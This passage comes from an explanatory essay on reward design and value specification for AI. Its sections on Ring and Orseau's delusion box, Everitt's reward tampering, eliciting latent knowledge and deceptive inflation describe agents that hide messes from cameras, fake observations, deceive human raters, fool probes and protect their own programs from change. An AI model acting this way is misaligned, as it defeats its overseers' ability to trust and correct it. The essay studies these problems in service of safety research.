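Legg seems to have the better case on happiness and smiley faces, because people leave so much evidence of what they mean by those words. The analogy of the safe works better for questions that people haven't settled. Legg also conceded that a machine with a good model of human ethics wouldn't necessarily adopt it as a goal, a point that later became central.

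### Do language models refute the argument?

Systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing have since provided a test of Legg's prediction, but the critics' basic point doesn't depend on them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* asks why machines couldn't learn human preferences if they can learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely. This replies to the objection about wrong extension, though someone who accepts the reply could still worry about forced smiles.

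Matthew Barnett made a more detailed case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), using GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. He separated the task of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of building a machine that cares about maximising that function. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when their words could be taken differently. Barnett concluded that designers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answer as the function. He stressed that this requires more than a machine that understands human values, because such a machine could lie or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

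Barnett's argument mainly answers the worry that the category will be extended wrongly, but it also partly answers the objection about forced smiles. Hibbard's 2001 proposal had to rely on something a simple recogniser could detect, such as a facial expression. A designer with a language model can ask it whether an outcome is good, and a competent model won't rate an outcome as good if people's faces have been wired into smiles. However, Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, which doesn't settle cases like Schiavo's.

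The usual defence is that machines were always going to understand human values, and the hard part was making them care. Barnett quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute was later called. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could of course work out what people value by reading Wikipedia, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

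The 2008 discussion supports this defence only in part. Yudkowsky did tell Legg that a machine that had learned to value smiles would keep pursuing them even if it knew the difference between smiles and happiness. But in the post itself he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories, such as "good", that no training data could fully specify. If that was the real problem, it matters a good deal that models now learn so many of those boundaries from data.

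Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for designers to use that understanding. He quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to be so good at language so early. A machine's knowledge of human values is much more useful to designers if it's available while they can still change the machine's goals.

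In one of the post's comparisons, Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later mastered Go by a fairly similar method, combined with a search through possible moves. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) describes how it played batches of games, checked which it had won and adjusted its network. But Go has exact rules for who has won, so a program can label any number of games without human help. Pope notes that this is much harder for open-ended tasks such as scientific research, and it is at least as hard for "good".

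Pope's main objection is to a different step in the argument, the assumption that a machine trained with a reward will try to get as much of that reward as possible by any means. He thinks this is false of realistic agents, because reward strengthens whatever kinds of thinking led to it. The result therefore depends on which situations the agent met in training and what it was thinking at the time. If a household robot earned all its smiles by cooking and telling jokes, it might come to value cooking and jokes and never take an interest in wiring faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's proposal would work, but he doesn't think the smiley-face example shows that it would fail.

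This reply applies mainly to forced smiles and to any plan to mass-produce molecular smiles. It doesn't show that the recogniser would classify new cases correctly, and it relies on the learning gap, which can hurt the designers as easily as help them.

### Filling the gaps between examples

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia responds to the counting argument by granting that a network could in principle do anything between its training examples, but she cites an experiment with addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59 (so 40 + 30 gives 11). Researchers trained a small network on 80% of the possible problems, and it learned a method that also solved the rest.

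Of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems, about 696 were missing from training. Each could have any of 59 answers, so roughly 59^696 complete answer tables fit the training data, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The network found the right one, which shows how much its bias contributed. The counting argument is correct about the number of alternatives, but it doesn't establish how likely a real learner is to choose a bad one. Addition is an unusually favourable case, though, because a short rule covers every problem, and nobody knows of a short rule for "good".

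In one of his two replies, Doomimir compares a language model to a captured alien forced to act in a play. She can learn every line of an obedient character, but her performance reveals nothing about what she plans to do after the show. The comparison concerns what the model cares about and doesn't dispute that it has learned the category. Simplicia answers that the alien had goals before she learned her lines, whereas a network starts with none and training fits it to human behaviour. A comment on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* makes a more practical criticism of Davis's evidence. In his example, the user tells GPT-4 that it needs to be shut down and asks whether that is OK. Nobody tries to shut it down, so the exchange shows only what the model writes about the subject.

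Doomimir's other reply returns to the problem of wrong extension. If designers use a language model to label plans as good or bad, a powerful enough planner will find bad plans that the model labels as good, just as it would find plans that fool a human judge. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Barnett's evidence doesn't cover this case, because GPT-4 was answering questions from ordinary users. Simplicia asks whether anyone needs a planner that powerful, when large numbers of cheap, humanlike systems might do the work.

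Later critics rely more on how models have behaved. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) reports that models have remained "really nice and somewhat naive" as developers applied more reinforcement learning. That is some evidence against the prediction that strong optimisation of a stand-in leads to alien values, but it is weaker evidence about category rewards, because a model's good behaviour doesn't show how a recogniser performs when an agent is searching for its mistakes.

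Image classifiers offer more direct evidence on that point. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes pictures that look ordinary to people but have been altered so that a classifier labels them as something quite different. A network that appears to recognize birds may therefore be using a category that only partly overlaps with the human one. Training can change this mismatch, however. In Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia notes that when researchers train a classifier on such pictures and then look for new ones that fool it, the pictures they find affect human perception too.

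## The view that reward should track the world and not its appearance

If the robot props a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera, even a perfect recogniser would classify the image as a tidy room. Some researchers therefore think that designers should stop rewarding images at all. In their view, an agent should judge a plan by its expected effects on the room and use the camera only as a source of evidence.

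### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what an ideal learner would do if it could edit its own inputs. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. At every step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a short program. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

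A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of the observation, so it can program the box to write 1 every time. Whether it does so depends on the probability p it assigns to the box existing. Let r̄ be the average reward the agent can earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, because the agent earns 1 if the box exists and can't earn less than 0 if it doesn't. Not using the box is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the agent earns at most r̄ on average if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄).

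An agent that earns 0.5 by doing the real task will switch once it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 will switch once it is about 91% sure. Doing the task well only delays the switch, because an agent that explores can become arbitrarily sure of the box.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, so the box can make it appear to have succeeded. The other tries to predict its next observation, and can use the box to make its observations trivially easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, since the box can't teach it anything about the world outside.

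They then supposed that the environment could alter the agent's own code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can get full reward for as long as its program stays intact, so the remaining danger is that something changes the program. It can overwrite the reward and leave its other observations unaltered, which helps it watch for threats. Such a robot would have a reason to stop its owner from taking the photograph down.

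Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs, and their agents have no limits on computing power. The results show what follows if an agent maximises its observed reward. Pope's objection to Yudkowsky, that training need not produce such an agent, applies here too.

### Tampering with the input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can corrupt a reward. The agent can change the reward function, for example by rewriting the recogniser's code, or it can change the information the function receives. The photograph is an example of the second, which the paper calls input tampering.

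They analysed it with a causal influence diagram, which has squares for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for causes. In the tidy-room case, one path runs from the robot's action to the state of the room, then to the image, then to the reward. Another runs from the action to the relation between room and image (for instance, whether anything is blocking the lens), then to the image and the reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Both the room and its relation to the image lie on such paths, so the robot may have an incentive to influence either, though the diagram doesn't prove that it does.

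In one sense the photograph doesn't change how the camera works, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by how the image relates to the features that matter for the task, such as where the socks are. That relation can vary harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head, but the agent tampers when it pushes the relation outside the range the designers intended. Carrying all the furniture into the garden isn't tampering by this definition, because the image of the bare room is accurate. The fault in that case lies in the reward function.

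Their example is a small grid where an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can see four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Whenever it visits a certain square, it adds a fake diamond to its view. It earns the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

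Here the agent sees through the same camera that determines its reward, so tampering with it would impair vision the agent may need to find its way. If the reward came from a separate camera, the agent could cover that camera and still see well. A robot may therefore have more reason to block a fixed camera on the bedroom wall than its own.

It may help to collect feedback about how good one state is from a different state. Demski and Garrabrant describe this arrangement, called decoupled reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to learn the right values even when some of the feedback is corrupt. For example, an owner looking in from the hallway can report that someone has taped a photograph over the camera lens, which the camera's own image wouldn't reveal.

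### Scoring plans by their results

An agent that maximises observed reward chooses the plan with the highest expected sum of r(o), the reward for each observation o. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility agent, which instead predicts the future that each plan would lead to and scores that future with its current utility function. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent seeking high output from a reward-issuing box will try to break into the box. If the agent instead uses the box to score its predicted futures, a plan to break in gets a low score, because the box in its current state assigns no value to break-ins.

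This protects the function that does the scoring, but its input matters too. If the input is only the latest image, the photograph still gets a high score. Dewey's function takes the whole history of actions and observations, so it can give a low score to any history in which the robot picked up a photograph. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function of this kind exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. But their proof isn't much use to a designer. In the grid example, the function rewards the agent only if it takes one step up and one step right and then stops, and a designer who knew those steps could program them directly.

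Hibbard, who had earlier wanted to reward recognised happiness, suggested a more practical input. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model's hidden states. Let h be the history of actions and observations, q the learned model, and z a possible history of hidden states. The utility of h is then

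u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

with the sum taken over every z. Put simply, the agent considers each way the world might be, given what it has seen, and weights the value of each by its probability. In the tidy-room notation, the robot picks the plan with the highest expected U(s) according to its present world-model.

Suppose cleaning has a 90% chance of leaving the room tidy, and the recogniser fires on 95% of tidy rooms and 5% of untidy ones. Holding up the photograph doesn't change the room, but the recogniser fires 99% of the time. Let U(s) be 1 for a tidy room and 0 for an untidy one. The expected reward for cleaning is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

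| Plan | Expected reward from the image | Expected U(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hold up the photograph | 0.99 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the middle column holds up the photograph, and one that maximises the last column cleans. Both have the same world-model, so both predict that the photograph would fool the recogniser. They differ only in which prediction they act on. A perfect recogniser would raise the image rewards to 0.90 and 1, so holding up the photograph would still get the higher image reward.

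Hibbard proved, in a small example, that his kind of agent would not use a delusion box, which would let it replace its view with anything it chooses. Three switches, s, r and v, change at every step according to a rule that has a 1% chance of going wrong. The agent can see s and v, and scores 1 whenever it correctly names the hidden switch r. Because r always takes the value that s had one step earlier, an agent that keeps watching is always right. Blocking its view lowers its expected score. Its next answer has a 99% chance of being right after one blocked step and about a 98% chance after three, and if it never looks again the chance falls towards 50%.

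That reason no longer applies if the rule is always right, since an agent that has learned the rule can then name r without looking. But this would do little harm, because the agent still scores only by naming the real r.

Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this by example and hadn't proved it for a broad class of agents. The approach also depends on a good world-model. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he observed that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

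### Reading the agent's beliefs

A reward function that depends on the agent's beliefs has to decode them correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can encode the same belief in different ways. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means that the room is 90% likely to be tidy. After more training, the agent's network might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability that the room is tidy would then reward the agent for making a mess.

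An agent that foresees this may try to protect its current world-model from any change, including improvements. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem with an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use. They show that such an agent has no reason to influence later versions of the model, as long as the model affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward function stays fixed.

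The agent's beliefs also can't contain more than its history reveals. Training a world-model only to predict camera images doesn't reward it for tracking the socks under the bed if no future image could show them. In the grid example, the agent saw the real diamonds before it tampered and can clear the fakes later, so remembering where the real ones are helps it predict what it will see. A designer can encourage this kind of tracking by rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is finished, which gives the agent a reason to produce evidence that it is.

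### Finding the room inside the model

The calculation with the photograph assumed that the designers could find "the room is tidy" in the robot's world-model. The designers can look up the right variable if the model was written by hand, but a learned model consists of many unlabeled numbers.

Hibbard distinguished three cases by how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model and define utility directly. If they know nothing, they can't define a model-based utility function. Designers know the physical world only in part, so they have to write a specification and hope that it matches some structure in the model the agent learns. To reward the health of a man named John Smith, for instance, they might give his name and address, a physical description and some photographs. This specification may match nothing in the model,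 or it may match several things.

Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching existed and didn't discuss how they would work. But matching photographs to a person requires a recogniser, so the recogniser gap reappears inside the agent. If the specification for "tidy room" happens to match the variable for what the camera shows, the photograph scores 0.99 again. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about systems that must identify people before learning what they want. They suspect that merely decent object recognition could lead the agent back to tampering. Even an agent that identifies people correctly might change what they want, for example by giving them a drug that makes them care only about taking it.

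John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) traces the difficulty to the fact that people care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In a statistical model, these inferred things are called latent variables. People care about the true values of these variables, not merely their own estimates. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily wants this to be true, even if they will never find out. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's world-model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model.

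Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and a machine can't satisfy that wish if there are no ghosts. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because what we learn from one tree helps to predict others, so even a machine with a very different world-model would probably notice the pattern. For the harder cases he describes a dilemma. A machine that uses a person's world-model will inherit its mistakes, but in a better model the things the person cares about may not exist.

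He also explains why asking people what they prefer isn't enough. A machine might show someone pictures from several possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. If a genocide is under way in one of them, the person will rank that world lower only if the pictures show it, perhaps in a news report. The machine may then infer that people want genocides kept out of the news. People could rank the machine's actions instead, but they would have to foresee the effects, and some actions may not fit their concepts, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted those of premodern people. A machine also can't learn everything people care about from their behavior, because a person may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

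### When the concepts change

Even if the designers find the right variable, the agent may later replace the model that contains it. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things and states it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the goal then no longer has a clear meaning.

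De Blanc proposes translating the states of the agent's new model into those of its old one. A function U assigns a value to each old state, and a map φ turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The value of a new state is then the expected value of U under those probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map from old states to new ones and checks how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total.

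He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end, and the place next to it, with its counterpart in the old corridor. It matched the new middle place about half to the second old place and half to the third. The right-hand end gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

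The same map gives stranger results for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the middle of the new corridor would get a reward of about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether that position should earn half credit, full credit or none.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also a favourable case, because the agent can see when it is at either end, and those observations mean the same in both models. No such observation connects the old concept of tidiness with the new one. However, people still care about chairs and warm rooms after learning quantum physics. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because our values are defined in terms of high-level descriptions, which can still hold after large changes in the underlying physics. They leave open what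 happens to values when the high-level description changes.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines whether designers could avoid this translation by asking the agent what is going on. In its example, an AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

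In such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

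They describe two reporters that such training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's beliefs into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Both answer correctly when the tampering is obvious, but when it is too subtle for a person to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator that it is safe.

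All the labels come from people who watched the video, so the labels can't favour the translator and may even favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong because something in the video misled them. The simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

This is the counting argument again, but with only two candidates. The question is also clearer, because people agree about what it means for a diamond to be in a vault, even though they differ about what makes a life good. The argument shows only that training might produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues accept that a network may more naturally learn the translator, since the predictor already represents what is happening. They count a method as a failure if they can think of any plausible case in which it goes wrong, a much stricter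 test than engineers usually apply.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because a capable enough system may find a way around them all. They also see something wrong with people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

### Judging from an incomplete view

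People who rate an agent's behaviour can also miss part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. They proved that under some conditions, people who see only part of what happened are certain to train the agent into deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means making performance look better than it is, and overjustification means sacrificing real performance to make a good impression.

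Suppose the owner of the flat watches a video of each attempt and estimates how good the result is.

| What the robot does | True value | Owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans everywhere, including out of shot | 8 | 6 |
| Cleans less, but shows each item to the camera | 7 | 7 |
| Pushes the mess out of shot | 3 | 9 |

Lang and colleagues assume that people usually prefer the option that seems better to them. In a common version of this assumption, the chance of preferring an option that seems better by d points is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Hidden mess seems 3 points better to the owner than thorough cleaning, so the owner would prefer it about 95% of the time. If the robot could not hide the mess, feedback would favour the show of cleaning, even though that leaves the flat slightly worse.

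The owner's estimate of a behaviour's value minus its true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. If the owner rates some behaviour above the best one, that behaviour has a higher estimate but a lower true value. It must therefore involve more overestimation than the best one does, as hiding the mess does, or less underestimation, as the show of cleaning does.

A designer who knows what the owner could and couldn't see can allow for it when interpreting the feedback. Lang and colleagues found that this sometimes identifies the owner's values completely, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback can fully identify them. For example, if every video leaves the owner thinking there is a 30% chance of a mess under the bed, that possibility lowers the owner's estimate of every video by the same amount and cancels out of every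 comparison. The owner's preferences would be identical whether they cared a great deal about the mess or not at all. Videos that sometimes show the area under the bed would reveal the difference.

This correction requires a model of what the owner believes on seeing each video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory of such models. It represents the person's ontology and what they infer from their observations, and it analyses which ambiguities remain and how to translate between ontologies. The designer therefore still has to find out which concepts the owner uses and connect them with those in the robot's world-model.

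## The view that value should attach to a concept the agent has already learned

Legg suggested that engineers could make a machine's own model of happiness its goal, and later researchers turned this idea into specific proposals. For example, the designers of a tidying robot would wait until its world-model contained the concept of a tidy room, find that concept, and edit the value function so that plans involving it score highly. They wouldn't define "tidy" or train a separate recogniser for it.

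Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, published a version of this view in 2023 and called it a plan for mediocre alignment. He couldn't say whether it would lead to a good future, but he knew of no better plan. It is meant for a machine that doesn't exist yet, whose learning would resemble the brain's learning within a lifetime. One part of the machine would have thoughts, including plans, and another would rate each thought as good or bad. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes it as one of two plans that are more specific and practical than the rest.

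### Loving the moon

Byrnes starts with the example of a teenager who hears the person she most admires say that the moon is wonderful, and is devoted to it from then on. She will probably look at the moon more often, and she might collect moon-themed cards or apply to become an astronaut. If a villain planned to blow the moon up, she would want to stop him. Nobody had to reward her for each of these things, because raising the value of one concept changed the value of every thought that contains it.

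In a simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the moon has a value of 10, everything else has a value of 0, and the moon makes up half of the thought of hanging a moon poster, that thought has a value of 5. In the thought of the moon's destruction, the moon is first present and then absent. Byrnes suspects that this drop gives the thought a negative value, though he isn't sure of the details.

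An intelligent moon lover might realise that calling the moon good is odd, since the moon is neither an action nor an outcome, but Byrnes doesn't think this would change what she wants. If someone tells you to put pebbles in your ears and you keep asking why, the explanation has to end with something you simply find good or bad. The same is true when a person or a machine reflects alone on what to do.

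Byrnes's example of a concept for the machine is "human flourishing". A machine that has taken in a lot of human language must have this concept in some form, or it couldn't understand the phrase. The designers could show it videos, record which parts of its network become active when someone says "human flourishing", and give that pattern a very high value, perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The machine would then favour plans that strongly activate the concept. Byrnes admits that the concept is a loose bundle of associations and that he can't predict what the machine would do with it. For example, it might stop people from altering themselves, because "transhuman flourishing" matches the concept poorly.

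A machine that valued only human flourishing might neglect to charge its battery. In principle it could work out each time that charging helps people to flourish, but a real machine would probably need to value such useful steps directly. Byrnes would let it learn those values after the main one, and hopes they would stay weaker. He concedes that the machine might one day decide to pursue them even if people flourished less as a result.

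"Being helpful" is harder to find in the network than "human flourishing", though it may seem a safer choice. The designers would have to record the machine's activity while it was sincerely trying to help, and its behaviour wouldn't show whether it was pretending. They also have to make the edit after the machine has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist.

### Could the machine fool itself?

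Byrnes argues that a machine that values human flourishing wouldn't try to make itself believe that everyone is flourishing. Like Dewey's observation-utility agent, it would use its present values to judge a plan to deceive itself, and the plan does nothing for real people. Similarly, if a villain is about to destroy the moon, someone who loves the moon won't try to convince herself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to her ceiling.

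But this protects whichever concept the designers chose, even if they chose the wrong one. The activity they recorded could stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing", or for someone saying them in a video. The machine might then produce endless recordings and resist correction. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, and he would study when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to before editing anything. The machine also has to learn that videos aren't real, which might require some training in a robot body.

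One commenter thought that people make this mistake all the time. Someone who believes that the moon is the paper circle will protect the paper. If you tell her that the moon is a distant rock, she will judge the correction by her present values, and giving up a moon she can easily protect for one she can't will look like a bad deal. Byrnes replied by separating three failures:

- The designers attach value to the wrong concept.
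- The machine has both short-term and long-term preferences, and acts on the short-term ones in ways that its long-term preferences count as bad.
- The machine has long-term preferences but misunderstands the world, so its actions don't satisfy them.

He thought that only the last two have clear human counterparts, because no designer chose a person's values. The commenter doubted that the cases can be separated so clearly. A man who enjoys a burrito from a dubious stall and is then ill for four hours could be an example of any of them. The distinction is still useful to a designer, because learning more may improve a machine that misunderstands the world but may only make one with the wrong concept better at pursuing it.

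### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a similar method called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a capable system contains a general process that searches for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. Researchers would find this process and the system's internal concept of what they want, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. Byrnes expects programmers to build a machine's beliefs and desires as separate parts, whereas Wentworth expects a network to learn both together, so researchers would have to find the search process as well as the concept.

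If this worked, it would close the learning gap, because the designers would set the goal directly instead of hoping that rewards produced it. They would still have to choose the right goal, so the naming gap would remain. Wentworth wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed system could cause trouble.

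Commenters mainly doubted that such a search process would exist. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs rules of thumb to decide which plans to consider, and those rules may suit only its original goal. For example, the chess program Stockfish relies on knowledge about which positions tend to lead to wins. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would be useless.

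Wentworth answered that some rules of thumb work for many goals. For any start and finish in a maze, a program can estimate the length of the route by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance. People also switch between goals easily. One of his colleagues had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, all for his job. This is good evidence that an intelligent system can pursue many goals, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the part of a brain that holds the current one.

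### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Both proposals require the machine to have a concept close to the one its designers mean. The usual reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to form the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. For example, a learner with limited memory can't use the position of every atom to predict what a bedroom will look like in an hour, but knowing where the socks are helps. People and robots should therefore both form a concept like "sock". A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that a machine's concepts of such things stabilise as its world-model improves, and so survive ontology shifts.

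If the hypothesis is true, it weakens the counting argument, because the world makes most possible categories unlikely. It also makes the pointers problem easier. How far the concepts of trained networks converge is an empirical question.

The hypothesis is more plausible for socks than for tidiness, because whether a desk is tidy depends partly on who works at it, while a sock's boundaries don't depend on anyone's preferences. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that even if a weak version holds, the machine's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy. Wentworth himself guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a machine's internal language than "human values".

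Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, adds that a powerful machine chooses between futures, and that a future with new technology may have different natural concepts. A concept that is sharp today could be blurred in a future the machine is considering creating. He knows of no concept that would stay sharp in every such future, be safe for a machine to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect people from other dangerous machines.

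### Rewards that read internal states

Designers can also use a learned concept without editing the value function, by making the reward depend on what happens inside the agent. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's actions and the outside world. His *Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that such rewards have a basic weakness, because a penalty meant for lying in practice punishes getting caught.

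Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of reward for a lie and loses 10 if the lie is detected. If people notice one lie in twenty, the average reward for a lie is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and training encourages lying. If a detector that reads the agent's internal activity flags nine in ten, the average is 1 − 9 = −8. Training then encourages lying again only if the agent learns to keep the detection rate below one in ten.

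People get rewards that depend on their own thoughts. Someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased, though nothing outside their head has changed. Hibbard's model-based utility also depends on internal state, since it scores the hidden states in an agent's world-model. Byrnes thinks a safe reward will have to depend on the agent's thoughts, but that this isn't enough. Curiosity, which rewards an agent for finding things it didn't expect, also depends on the agent's internal state, and he thinks it makes matters worse.

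### Training a language model on its own concepts

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested a reward based on a model's internal concepts. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity and estimate how likely a concept is to apply.

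The researchers used about 20,000 questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with a web search. The researchers used Gemini's labels to train one probe that locates claims and another that estimates whether a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the problem. The reward is that estimate multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and relevance. Training lasted 360 steps.

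The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model's own answers. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. At each correction, the system generated 32 candidates and used the probes to help choose one. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so the 58% figure overstates the effect of training with the reward.

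Without inserted corrections, Gemma made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so its improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. The monitoring still caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

Another comparison is better evidence that learned concepts are useful. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 candidate corrections for each false claim, then chose among them either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. The probes picked successful corrections nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's ratings did. Gemma's network evidently contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its written ratings. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated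 $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

Probes partly answer Yudkowsky's counting argument. A small probe that reads existing concepts can draw far fewer boundaries than a large network trained from scratch, so fewer wrong categories will fit the labels. But the labels still came from an outside model, Gemini, and the probes may have learned some of its mistakes. Gemini also judged the final results, so if it made the same mistake both times, only the researchers' manual checks could have caught it.

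A model trained against a probe might learn to fool it. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the model in training. They found that the model learned the task instead of evading the probes, though they accept that longer training might change this. The drawback is that the probes measure how the original network represents a text, which may differ from what the trained model believes or intends. The reward is therefore closer to a recogniser built from ready-made concepts than to a reading of the agent's own mind. Byrnes had proposed editing a value function, which Prasad and colleagues did not do.

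Other researchers have also kept their probes fixed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model with rewards from a probe on a second, frozen language model. The probe was trained on 450 responses, and the labels cost about $2.43. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a reward computed from the internal activity of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The researchers froze the network that computes the reward so that its readings would keep the same meaning during training, and left methods for updating it to future work.

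### Keep updating, or stop?
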